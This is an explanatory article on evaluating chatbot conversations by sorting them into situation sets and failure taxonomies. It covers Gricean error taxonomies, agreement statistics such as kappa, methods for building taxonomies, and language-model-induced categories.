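# Evaluating AI conversations by sorting them into situations and failure types

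## What does it mean to evaluate conversations by sorting them?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude hold far more conversations than anyone could read, so evaluating how well they behave requires some way to summarize those conversations. A common method is to draw up a fixed list of categories, assign each conversation or message to one or more of them, and count how many fall into each. The assigning can be done by people or by language models, the text-trained programs that chatbots run on. Evaluators can then use the counts to compare two versions of a system or find the requests it handles worst.

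Researchers sort conversations using two kinds of list, and tend to call both taxonomies. A situation set is a fixed list of kinds of conversation, which evaluators use to test a system or describe how people use it. A failure taxonomy is an organised list of the ways a conversation with a system can go wrong, with a definition for each.

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The correct answer is 1932, but the assistant says 1936 without expressing any doubt and adds a line about the crowds on the day. The user writes "Great, thanks!" and leaves.

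The situation here is a factual question. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) includes "direct fact question" among 57 request types developed from 1,193 public conversations with chatbots. An annotator could assign this category before seeing the reply, and it would stay the same if the assistant had got the year right.

Sorted by failure, the bridge conversation is a case of wrong information that nobody noticed. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) calls this pattern the Confidence Trap, in which the assistant gives incorrect information "with unwarranted certainty, and the user accepts it without challenge" (definition reprinted in *A paradox of AI fluency*, 2026). It is one of eight patterns Potts and Sudhof found in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. In 79% of the failures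 they identified, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, so an evaluator who waited for complaints would have missed most of them. A search for visible trouble would also miss the bridge conversation, and some earlier work has this limit. *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, 2015) classified errors only where annotators thought the conversation had become hard to continue.

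An evaluator uses a situation set to choose what to test and a failure taxonomy to record what went wrong. Neither list can replace the other. Suppose a company logs 20 cases of unnoticed wrong information in one month and 40 in the next. The assistant may have become worse, or users may have asked twice as many factual questions. The company can only tell which by counting situations as well.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) measures both situations and failures. The company estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also scored a new version of GPT-5 as 92% compliant with the behaviour it wanted on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, the new version's 8% failure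 rate is not an estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use.

Some lists mix situations with failure types. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) applies 28 categories to the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One category covers users who express suicidal thoughts, which is a situation the chatbot has to handle. Another covers chatbots that present themselves as sentient, which is a failure by the chatbot. Adding the two kinds of category together would give a total that doesn't measure how often the situations arose or how often the chatbot failed.

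### Origin in spoken dialogue systems

Lists of conversational failures are older than today's chatbots. In the 1990s engineers were building systems that took bookings by voice, and *Grice Incorporated* (Dybkjær, Bernsen and Dybkjær, 1996) describes work on one for flight tickets. Before the system existed, a person simulated it in seven rounds of trials, which produced 125 recorded dialogues. The researchers analysed 120 examples of trouble between the user and the simulated system, treated each as a breach of some principle of cooperative conversation, and arrived at 14 principles.

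They then compared their principles with the maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice had proposed in 1975, which he said people observe in order to cooperate in conversation. The maxims fall into four groups: quantity (say as much as the exchange needs and no more), quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, brief and orderly). Grice wanted to explain how listeners work out what a speaker means when the speaker breaks a maxim on purpose. Dybkjær and colleagues argued that conversations get stuck at the points where a booking system breaks a maxim by accident, and the maxims became part of a checklist of system errors.

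*Principles for the design of cooperative spoken human-machine dialogue* (Bernsen, Dybkjær and Dybkjær, 1996) presents a consolidated list of 24 principles for evaluating dialogue as well as designing it. Grice's maxims covered only some of the problems, so the researchers kept extra principles about telling users what the machine can and cannot do, allowing for what users already know, and repairing misunderstandings.

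The comparison also showed that nothing in the original 14 corresponded to Grice's maxims of truth and evidence. The researchers explained that nobody designs a ticket system to give false information, so the matter had never come up as a design problem. They added the two maxims from Grice. Without them, the list the researchers first drew from their own data would have had no place for the bridge conversation. However, Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, found Grice's maxims hard to apply to open-ended chat with machines.

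### Choices in designing a list

Anyone designing a list of categories has to decide what unit to label. Shelby and colleagues label each user turn. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 249,834 conversations with Claude, labels whole conversations. In the bridge example, the wrong year appears in one assistant message, but an annotator would also need the user's next message to label the error "unnoticed". If the user puts 1936 into an essay and returns a week later for help with the conclusion, the harm is visible only in that user's history.

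The choice of unit also changes the numbers, sometimes a lot. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 825,000 exchanges donated by 300 ChatGPT users. Users followed a suggestion from the model in 18.3% of turns, while the share of conversations with at least one such turn rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period of the data. Both figures are correct. Part of the difference between such figures is arithmetic. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of containing a fault, about 40% of conversations with ten replies will contain at least one. The failure rate per conversation can therefore rise simply because people talk for longer.

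OpenAI's figures have the same property. It reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Its suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, differ in definition as well as unit, so the ratio between them is not meaningful. The user figure counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

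Harms that build up slowly are the best argument for taking the history as the unit. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that emerge only across separate conversations, where an early one contains a faint sign of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks innocent by itself. An evaluator can still study a long history through small units. Moore and colleagues had a language model label 391,562 messages one at a time, each with the three messages before it for context, and then looked at the order of the labels. Messages of romantic interest, for instance, tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation.

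Even a "conversation" has no clear boundaries, because people return to an open chat window with a new subject. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used the chat histories of 2,626 people, with more than 1.1 million user prompts. The study split sessions of more than ten prompts wherever the words of consecutive prompts stopped overlapping and left shorter sessions whole, which produced about 395,000 "conversations". A different splitting rule would have changed that total and any rate calculated per conversation.

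The designer must also decide whether an item can have more than one category, since a reply may be both false and rude. If the annotator has to pick one, the shares add up to 100% and the table is easy to read, but it omits the other fault. Allowing several categories records both faults, but the shares then overlap. OpenAI notes this overlap in its own figures, since a user may show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines the two approaches. It instructs the annotating model to name the most harmful error as the primary one, then list any others and cite the turns that serve as evidence.

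A list may be flat, like the eight patterns of Potts and Sudhof, or it may have levels. Shelby and colleagues group 57 request types into 14 strategies, and those into 6 modes. For example, "direct fact question" belongs to the retrieval strategy, which belongs to the information seeking mode. An evaluator with a small sample can count at the broadest level, where the groups are large enough to compare, and use narrower levels when there is more data. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* also has levels, with 844 narrow clusters under 47 broad ones, but it divides them among 17 facets. Each facet is a separate question about the same conversation, such as which task the user requested or how critical that task was. Facets let an evaluator cross-tabulate the answers to different questions, which a single tree does not.

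A catch-all category, usually called "other", is for items that fit nowhere else. It is easy to confuse with "none", which the instructions in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* offer for dialogues without a notable problem. Those instructions also forbid new labels, so an annotator who finds a fault missing from the list must assign it to the nearest category or mark the dialogue "none". *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, had a related problem. A language model judged whether each user's task had been completed, but the researchers found that the "incomplete" cases were largely conversations with no concrete task, some consisting only of the word "Hi". They therefore treated the measure as a proxy for how concrete the task was. A "no task" category would probably have covered most of those cases. Shelby and colleagues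 could place all 1,247 user turns in a new sample, though this was easier because they had a category for uninterpretable messages.

Evaluators have alternatives to sorting. They can ask for overall ratings, as *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) did for user satisfaction and usefulness. They can also compare two conversations and ask which is better. *RankJudge* (2026) tests AI judges on such pairs, but gives a judge credit only if it also finds the flawed turn and names the type of failure. Or evaluators can read conversations without a list of categories. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators described what had gone wrong in 200 failed exchanges between AI systems before they saw any categories.

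### Measuring agreement

Counts of categories mean little if two annotators would have produced different ones. Inter-annotator agreement is how often independent annotators give the same item the same category. As a raw percentage it flatters the annotators, because some matches come about by luck. The usual correction is kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

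A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*).

Suppose two annotators, A and B, each judge the same 100 conversations for failure:

| | B: failure | B: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
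| A: failure | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A: no failure | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 of the 100 conversations (2 + 90), so observed agreement is 0.92. Chance agreement is how often they would match if each assigned six failure marks at random. Both would mark a given conversation as a failure with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, and neither would with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, for a total of about 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

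Agreement is 0.92 but kappa is only 0.29 because failures are rare. In 90 of the 92 matches, neither annotator saw anything wrong, and about 88 such matches would be expected by chance. Of the ten conversations that at least one annotator flagged, both flagged only two. If failures had been common, with both annotators flagging 46 conversations and neither flagging another 46, the same eight disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.84.

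Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show the effect in real data in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53 of them (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the dogs were fit for breeding. When the researchers rebalanced the table but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa can also fall below zero, as it did for *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla. Two raters approved almost everything and agreed on 90.4% of items, but chance agreement was 90.5%, so kappa was −0.011. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, kappa was exactly 0.000 on some subsets because one annotator had given every item the same label, which makes chance agreement equal observed agreement whatever labels the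 other annotator chooses.

Statisticians disagree about the remedy. One candidate is Gwet's AC1, which keeps the form of the equation but estimates chance agreement differently. The formula in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives an AC1 of about 0.91 for the 100 conversations above. According to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), some statisticians recommend AC1 where categories are rare and samples small, while others reply that it rests on a different model of chance and so measures something different. For someone looking for rare failures, 0.91 seems too reassuring. Kowalska and colleagues describe a more informative option, reporting agreement separately for each category. Here that gives 0.96 for "no failure" and 0.33 for "failure", and the second figure should worry anyone who intends to count failures.

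Kappa can be low even when the category is not rare. Two people who judged task completion for *Adopt ≠ Adapt* agreed on 62% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.25. That is close to the 0.29 of the worked example, but chance agreement for *Adopt ≠ Adapt* must have been only about half, so the annotators disagreed on many ordinary cases. Moore and colleagues reported higher kappas of 0.613 among the human annotators and 0.566 between them and the language model. Researchers often call values like these "moderate" or "substantial", though James points out that the thresholds are not universally accepted, and even a high kappa doesn't show whether the category was worth agreeing on. A reader can tell rare failures from unclear definitions by looking at the full table of agreements and disagreements, which has four numbers for a yes-or-no category.

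## How do researchers build the categories by hand?

Annotators often disagree because a definition is unclear, and many published papers do not explain how their authors developed the definitions. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) reviews 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business. Thirty of them did not identify a method. The researchers classed 24 papers, including some of those 30, as intuitive, meaning that the authors proposed whatever categories seemed sensible to them.

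Nickerson and colleagues offered a step-by-step procedure as a replacement. Shelby and colleagues followed it for their list of request types. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) added further guidance eight years after the original procedure.

### Alternating between cases and theory

The researcher begins with an organising question, which Nickerson and colleagues call the meta-characteristic. This question should depend on how people will use the categories. In their example, a taxonomy of computers, buyers who care about power need categories based on processor speed and memory, while buyers who care about everyday use need categories based on the interface and the number of programs the computer can run at once. Researchers who skip this step tend to collect every feature they notice and hope to find a pattern. Nickerson and colleagues concede,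 though, that in their own work the organising question sometimes became clear only partway through.

Next the researcher writes down the conditions for stopping, and then works in rounds. A round can start from cases or from theory. To start from cases, the researcher takes a sample, looks for features that tell the cases apart, and groups those features into dimensions. To start from theory, the researcher thinks up dimensions from existing knowledge and then checks whether real cases fall under them. Someone with plenty of data but little knowledge of the field should start from cases, and someone with plenty of knowledge but little data should start from theory. Someone with neither should learn more first. The researcher checks the stopping conditions after every round and can switch routes at any time.

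Some of the conditions are objective. The researcher must have examined all the cases or a representative sample, the last round must not have added, merged or split any category, no category may duplicate another, and every category must contain at least one case. The others are matters of judgement. The list should be concise, robust (detailed enough to tell cases apart), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. Making the list more concise tends to make it less robust, and the procedure lets the researcher decide how to balance the two.

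The rule that every category must contain a case is risky for failure taxonomies. Researchers must find a case for each empty category or delete it. This keeps a set of situations tidy, but it can remove a fault from a failure taxonomy just because it hasn't happened yet. Dybkjær and colleagues had no examples of a booking system giving false information, so the rule would have made them leave out the maxims of truth and evidence. Nickerson and colleagues let researchers choose which objective conditions to apply, and anyone listing failures would do well to drop this rule.

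They demonstrate the procedure by classifying how people interact with mobile applications. The first three cases (voice calls, messaging and mobile TV) gave them two dimensions: whether the interaction happens in real time and which way information flows. Five more cases added whether the user makes a payment. The researchers then set the cases aside and reasoned their way to a distinction between public and private applications. Another four cases added whether people use the application alone or in a group. A second round of reasoning added whether the application uses the person's location and whether it uses their identity. The last three cases added nothing, so the researchers stopped after six rounds, with 15 applications and seven dimensions.

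Location became a dimension only in the fifth round, when the researchers were not looking at new cases, even though the second round's sample had included mobile navigation and an application for buying content based on where the user is. This is a problem for saturation, the usual test of whether a list is finished, in which researchers stop when reading more conversations yields no new categories. Several cases in a row with nothing new may mean that the list is complete, or that the reader has stopped asking new questions. Even an attentive reader who finds nothing new in a few hundred conversations can rule out only categories that are fairly common.

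Nickerson and colleagues call their five qualities necessary but not sufficient for a good taxonomy. The only sufficient condition they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, and they admit that this is circular.

### A situation set from chat logs

Shelby and colleagues organised their categories around the question "What is the user asking of the AI system?", which an annotator must be able to answer from the message itself. They left out the user's motive because a curious person and a malicious one can make the same request. They also treated topic, tone, satisfaction and possible harm as separate layers that an evaluator could add later. As a result, the list includes almost no failures by the chatbot. It does include corrective feedback from users, but that covers only the failures users complain about.

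In the first round, three researchers read 200 randomly chosen dialogues from WildChat and ShareGPT, another public collection of chatbot conversations. All three coded the same 50 to compare their interpretations, then divided the other 150 among themselves. They started without a list of categories and took notes on what each user was doing, prompted by questions such as which verbs people chose and whether anything felt unexpected. They met every week to discuss their notes. In the second round, they coded 200 more dialogues together. The first author then coded another 499 alone to add material and check whether new ideas were still turning up. In total, they coded 899 dialogues (896 in another passage of the paper). Most were short, with a median of two user turns.

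For the third round, the researchers read earlier theoretical work on web search, library science, human-computer interaction and speech acts. They found several kinds of request that had been rare in the 899 dialogues. One was the tip-of-the-tongue search, in which someone tries to identify a film or book they half remember. Others were requests for news and some of the ways people check that they and the system understand each other. An evaluator who tested only what was common in the sample could easily fail to notice that a chatbot handles these badly. The researchers did not adopt any existing scheme in full, because many dealt with libraries or with conversation between people.

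Two authors then grouped the notes into request types, wrote definitions, and arranged the types into strategies and modes. Four of the six modes cover what people want done: finding information, processing it, getting guidance or having a task carried out, and creating content. The fifth is social interaction, such as greetings. The sixth, meta-conversation, covers messages that manage the conversation itself, for example by giving the chatbot a persona. One author re-read the dialogues to confirm that every user turn fit somewhere in the 14 strategies and 57 request types.

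To test the result, the first author labelled 294 new dialogues from the same two collections. All 1,247 user turns fitted the existing modes and strategies, which the researchers took as confirmation of saturation. The total of 1,193 conversations that Shelby and colleagues give for the taxonomy is the 899 plus these 294.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers defined saturation only for the 20 modes and strategies. These categories are broad, so researchers soon stop finding new ones. Almost any question fits under "information seeking", for example, so the absence of a seventh mode is little evidence about whether there should be a 58th request type. The test dialogues also came from the collections that the researchers had already been reading, so the test doesn't show that the categories work for other products. It does provide some evidence that they work across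 languages, since just over half of the dialogues were in English and the rest were in 20 other languages, which the team read through machine translation.

The choice of annotator matters more. The first author had coded over half of the development dialogues alone, had helped write the definitions and could give a turn several labels. Someone who knows what each category was meant to include can usually fit a difficult message into one, even when a person with only the written definitions might not be able to.

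Shelby and colleagues did not calculate inter-annotator agreement. They explain that the early coding was exploratory and that they resolved differences through discussion. This is reasonable, since an agreement score would mean little while the categories were still changing. But the categories were fixed by the time of the test, and a second annotator could have labelled the same 294 dialogues. The researchers say that some boundaries are subjective, such as the one between asking for an example and asking for creative content. A request for a sample cover letter could plausibly go in either category. The test therefore supports the claim that the list has a place for most messages, but it does not show whether two people would put a message in the same category.

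### Failures derived from theory

Researchers working with Ryuichiro Higashinaka in Japan have done much more to measure agreement on types of failure. They published two taxonomies in 2015, one based on theory and one on data, and combined them in 2021.

Both of the 2015 lists drew on 1,146 text chats in Japanese. In these chats, 116 people, mostly dialogue researchers and their collaborators, talked with a system built on a chat service from the telecoms company NTT DOCOMO. Annotators labeled each system message by how hard it would be to continue the conversation after it. About 40% of their labels indicated at least a possible breakdown.

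For the theory-driven list, Higashinaka and colleagues combined Grice's four maxims with the error's scope, which is how much of the conversation an annotator has to read to see the error. Some errors are visible in a single message, some only beside the user's previous turn, and others only with the wider conversation or knowledge of the outside world. The finished list has 16 types. Eight came from Grice's maxims, and the researchers added the other eight from what they saw in the chats, so it is a coincidence that the total equals four maxims times four scopes.

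| Scope | Types from Grice's maxims | Types added from observation |
|---|---|---|
| Single utterance | None | Syntactic error; semantic error; uninterpretable |
| Response to the previous turn | Excess or lack of information; non-understanding; no relevance; unclear intention | Misunderstanding |
| Wider context | Excess or lack of proposition; contradiction; non-relevant topic; unclear relation | Topic switch error |
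| Outside the conversation | None | Lack of common ground; lack of common sense; lack of sociality |

The researchers divided 580 troublesome messages into ten batches, and three annotators per batch chose one type for each message. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.239 for the 16 types and was only 0.098 in one batch. Even for the four scopes, which look easy to tell apart, average kappa was 0.400.

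The six pairs of types that annotators confused most often were all within the response scope, and they accounted for about a fifth of all confusions. The most common confusion was between "non-understanding" and "no relevance". In one of the researchers' examples of non-understanding, a user says they have been into video games lately and the system asks whether they stay away from video games. To choose between the two types, an annotator has to guess what the system understood, which can't be checked from the message.

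Dybkjær and colleagues had used the same Gricean maxims successfully on a flight-booking system. Higashinaka and colleagues suggest that chat is different because their chat system's messages were so uncooperative that a reader could not tell which maxim they had broken. Grice never claimed that a speaker can break only one maxim at a time, so forcing annotators to pick one probably lowered agreement further.

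As a stopgap, the researchers proposed merging the eight Gricean types into a single "cooperativeness error", which raised kappa to 0.358. But by their counts, those eight types had received 72% of all the labels, so an evaluator using the merged list would learn little about most errors except that they were uncooperative.

### Failures derived from comments

Higashinaka, Mizukami and colleagues (2015) built the second list from annotators' complaints. In *Fatal or not?*, they had 24 annotators mark the system's messages in 100 of the chats and invited them to say what was wrong. The annotators wrote 1,511 comments about messages that they thought made the conversation impossible to continue. The researchers grouped these comments with a statistical method called the Chinese restaurant process, which places comments in clusters one at a time. It favours clusters that are already large and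 that use similar words, but always leaves some chance of starting a new one, so the researchers did not have to choose the number of clusters in advance. The method produced 17 clusters, and the researchers named each one after reading its comments and most typical words.

Several of the resulting types are concrete, unlike the Gricean ones. To apply "ignore user question" (134 comments), an annotator only has to see that the user asked something and the system did not answer. Others are of little use, including the largest cluster, "general quality" (259 comments), from which a developer can learn almost nothing about what to fix. The method also separated "expression error" from "word usage error", which the researchers later judged too similar to keep apart.

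The smallest cluster, "social error", had four comments and no typical words. This system rarely insulted anyone, so a list built from complaints about it barely covers insults. The theory-driven list had included "lack of sociality" as one of its 16 types. That type was among the eight that came from observation, which limits the contrast between the two lists. But the researchers had set up a scope for errors that depend on the outside world, and setting up a scope leads researchers to ask what belongs in it, even when they have few examples.

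The list of categories also changed with the choice of which comments to include. Adding comments on milder, "possible" breakdowns brought the total to 3,329 comments and produced six more clusters, which held about 13% of the comments. Most of the new clusters concerned missing information, such as a sentence without an object. People can usually recover from that by asking, so it had not appeared among the serious breakdowns. A researcher who reads only the worst conversations will therefore find fewer categories and may not realize that some are missing.

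Higashinaka and colleagues also scored each type from 0 to 1 by how closely it was associated with the number of annotators who called a message a breakdown. "Unclear intention" and "contradiction" had drawn similar numbers of comments, 113 and 107, but scored 0.36 and 0.14. "Expression error" scored 0.02. Ranking the types by number of comments alone would give contradictions about the same priority as unclear messages, although contradictions were much less closely associated with breakdowns.

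The list drawn from theory included distinctions that annotators could not see in the text. The list drawn from comments covered faults that people had noticed, but only those of one system in one year. When the researchers returned to the subject in 2021, they worried that the data-driven categories reflected "a particular technical stage" and might not fit the errors of later systems.

### Combining the two lists

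For the integrated taxonomy, Higashinaka and colleagues kept the four scopes, renamed the last one "society", and added a distinction between form and content. An error of form breaks a convention that a reader can check fairly directly. If a user asks what the system eats and it replies that it likes sports, it has not given the kind of answer the question called for. A reply with an error of content has the right form but is still flawed. If the user asks whether the system has any favourite sweets, answering only "yes" is technically an answer, but the user obviously wanted to know which ones. The researchers then fitted the types from both earlier lists into this framework, renaming, merging or splitting them where necessary.

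| Scope | Errors of form | Errors of content |
|---|---|---|
| Utterance | Uninterpretable; grammatical error | Semantic error; wrong information |
| Response | Ignore question; ignore request; ignore proposal; ignore greeting | Ignore expectation |
| Context | Unclear intention; topic transition error; lack of information | Self-contradiction; contradiction; repetition |
| Society | Lack of sociality | Lack of common sense |

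The researchers had 400 dialogues from three chat systems. They used 240 to develop the taxonomy and 80 to test it, and set the last 80 aside for future work. From the test dialogues they took 599 system messages that at least half of 30 earlier annotators had judged to be actual or possible breakdowns. Two experts in language annotation and ten crowd workers (non-experts hired online) labelled these messages with all three taxonomies. This time the annotators could give a message more than one type, and the researchers adapted kappa to split the weight between the labels.

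| Taxonomy | Kappa, experts | Kappa, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven (16 types) | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Data-driven (13 of the 17 types) | 0.362 | 0.427 |
| Integrated (17 types) | 0.567 | 0.488 |

With the integrated list, at least half of the crowd workers agreed on the type or types for 507 of the 599 messages, compared with 347 for the data-driven list and 126 for the theory-driven list. On both older lists, crowd workers agreed with each other more than the experts did, which suggests that expertise helped little when the definitions were poor.

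Part of the gain may come from the dialogues used to design the integrated list. The researchers designed it while looking at dialogues from all three systems in the test, whereas the chats behind the 2015 lists came from only one of them. But they also improved the data-driven list before the comparison by removing three of its vaguest types, including "general quality", and merging the two about wording, which left the 13 types shown in the table. The integrated list still did better, even though annotators had to choose among more types, so the choice of dialogues is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

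The changes in individual labels are better evidence that the definitions improved. Annotators reliably applied "ignore question" to messages they had previously split between "non-understanding" and "unclear intention", because they no longer had to guess what the system had understood. Adding "wrong information" also helped with messages they had previously called irrelevant, unconnected or lacking in common sense.

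Annotators still confused three pairs of types, and all three pairs involved "unclear intention":

- **Ignore question and unclear intention.** Annotators often gave both labels to one message, since a system that doesn't answer a question also leaves the user wondering why it said what it did.
- **Topic transition error and unclear intention.** In one chat about death, the system remarked that watermelons don't grow on trees. Some annotators saw a sudden change of subject. Others sensed a link to what came before but could not work out the point.
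- **Lack of information and unclear intention.** This happened with short messages, such as "Plans sound good" in a conversation about travel. Annotators who could not fill in the missing words chose "lack of information", and those who could were left puzzled about the purpose.

"Unclear intention" describes the reader's reaction more than it describes the message, and several faults can cause that reaction. It was the most common error type in two of the three systems, so a large share of their errors fell into the category with the least certain boundaries.

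The researchers also applied the taxonomy to two newer chatbots built on neural networks, which learn to reply from many example conversations. One was Hobbyist, a Japanese version of BlenderBot trained on 2.1 billion pairs of Twitter messages. The other, ILYS-AOBA, had a similar design but less training data. The table gives the share of each system's errors that fell into each of four error types. DCM, DIT and IRS are the three older systems.

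| Error type | DCM | DIT | IRS | Hobbyist | ILYS-AOBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore question | 24.4% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Unclear intention | 33.4% | 17.0% | 45.8% | 9.4% | 20.5% |
| Wrong information | 0.2% | 56.5% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 18.1% |
| Self-contradiction | 2.3% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 27.2% | 12.0% |

Higashinaka and colleagues concluded that newer systems tend to give wrong information and contradict themselves, while older ones ignored questions and said things for no clear reason. The figures support the claim about self-contradiction better than the one about wrong information, because DIT, an older system, had a higher share of wrong information than either new system. The sample was also small, with only ten dialogues from each new chatbot. The figures are shares of errors, so they do not show that the newer, neural systems contradicted themselves more often per message.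 If a system stops ignoring questions, every other error type makes up a larger share of the remaining errors.

Still, self-contradiction was almost absent in the older systems (DCM, DIT and IRS) but was the second most common error in Hobbyist. A researcher who had shortened the list of errors to fit the older systems might reasonably have deleted it.

### Reusing the list on other data

Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues (2023) pruned the list in *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback*. They wanted to know whether existing dialogue datasets contain enough errors, and enough user reactions to them, to train better systems. They applied the integrated taxonomy to 1,200 English dialogues, 200 from each of six widely used datasets, and found only 79 errors.

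Petrak and colleagues dropped "uninterpretable", "grammatical error", "semantic error" and "lack of information" because these types never appeared. They also found the first three ambiguous. They merged other types that seemed too similar, such as ignoring a proposal and ignoring a request. They also found errors that the original list didn't cover, such as a system getting a detail of a request wrong, which is now an "attribute error". The revised taxonomy has ten types: ignore question, ignore request, ignore expectation, attribute error, factually incorrect, topic transition error, conversationality, unclear intention, lack of sociality and lack of common sense.

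"Factually incorrect" covers errors like the one in the bridge conversation, which an earlier definition could exclude. Higashinaka and colleagues had defined "wrong information" as information so clearly wrong that the message becomes hard to interpret, such as a claim that Bob Dylan was a member of the Beatles. A reply that wrongly gives 1936 as the year a bridge opened is easy to interpret, so on a strict reading it would not count, even if somebody had flagged it. Petrak and colleagues removed that condition, so the wrong year now has a category, though annotators still need to know or look up the right one.

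The deletions are harder to justify, because in four of the six datasets both speakers were human, and Petrak and colleagues treated one of them as "the system". As one would expect of people, they rarely produced uninterpretable messages or forgot what they had just said, which is weak evidence about what chatbots do. The errors were also unevenly spread across the datasets. In a second sample of 1,155 dialogues, annotated with the revised list, the researchers found 188 errors, 138 of them in a single dataset of conversations with one chatbot. Most of that chatbot's errors were ignored questions and abrupt changes of topic. In a dataset where people discussed encyclopaedia articles, more than half of the errors were factual.

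To compare the original and revised lists, the researchers had nine experts annotate 600 of these dialogues, with two experts per dialogue. The researchers also labeled the dialogues themselves. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The "filtered" dialogues in the table contain a user sentence that resembles a known complaint, such as a request for clarification.

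| Dialogues | Original taxonomy | Revised taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Between people, filtered | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Between people, random | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| With a chatbot, filtered | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| With a chatbot, random | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The revised list did better in all four rows, but by only 0.01 or 0.02 in three of them. The comparison also slightly favoured the revised list, because the experts used it to label the dialogues. The researchers then translated those labels back into the original types, asking for a second judgement only where types had been merged. No expert annotated the dialogues from scratch with the original list.

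Agreement depended far more on the kind of dialogue than on the choice of list. Petrak and colleagues attribute the low agreement on conversations between people to politeness, because people hint at each other's mistakes but tell a chatbot directly that it is wrong. Annotators seem to have relied on those reactions, since agreement on chatbot dialogues fell from about 0.9 to 0.4 when the researchers stopped selecting dialogues that contained them. In the random dialogues, users ignored 42 of the 58 errors. Agreement measured on conversations in which users complain is therefore a poor guide to agreement on errors that users ignore.

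In one of the mergers, Petrak and colleagues combined "self-contradiction" and "repetition" into "conversationality", reasoning that both were rare and appeared only when a system had lost track of the conversation. This would cause trouble for anyone who used the revised list on a newer system. Two years earlier, those two types had made up 37% of Hobbyist's errors. They may also need different repairs, since a system can avoid repeating itself by checking its last few messages, but to avoid contradictions it has to keep track of everything it has said about itself.

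## Can language models build and apply the categories?

Building a list of categories by hand takes a lot of reading, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. A model can induce categories, which means reading conversations and proposing a list, or it can assign conversations to categories that somebody has already defined. It may do one job well and the other badly, so an evaluator needs evidence about each.

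When a model both builds and applies the categories, there is an additional risk. *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies*, from Microsoft Research, points out that such a list has no outside validation and that a feedback loop may develop. For example, a model that creates a vague category may also apply it without flagging the vagueness, and the counts will look normal.

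### Two ways to induce a list

Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024), in *TnT-LLM*, describe a method that Microsoft researchers tried on conversations with Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine. It has four steps:

1. A cheap model summarises each conversation in about 20 words, guided by the purpose of the list (such as finding out what users want).
2. A model reads the first batch of 200 summaries and proposes named categories with short descriptions.
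3. The model reads another batch, notes where the current list fits it badly and revises the list. It repeats this for further batches.
4. A last prompt asks the model to check the format and quality of the result.

The researchers ran the process ten times and kept the list that did best on conversations they had set aside.

People still make important decisions in this process. Wan and colleagues chose the organising question and told the model to produce ten categories of user intent and 25 of subject matter. They also filtered out harmful or inappropriate conversations, so the model had nothing on which to base a category for dangerous requests. An evaluator planning safety tests would need another source of examples of dangerous requests.

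Fewer than 0.5% of the test conversations fell into "other". This is not very impressive, because high coverage is easy with ten broad categories, just as it was for Shelby and colleagues, who could place every message in one of six modes. Wan and colleagues also tested accuracy by showing raters the assigned category beside a random one from the same list and asking which fitted better. A random category will often be obviously wrong, so raters can prefer the assigned category even when it is slightly off.

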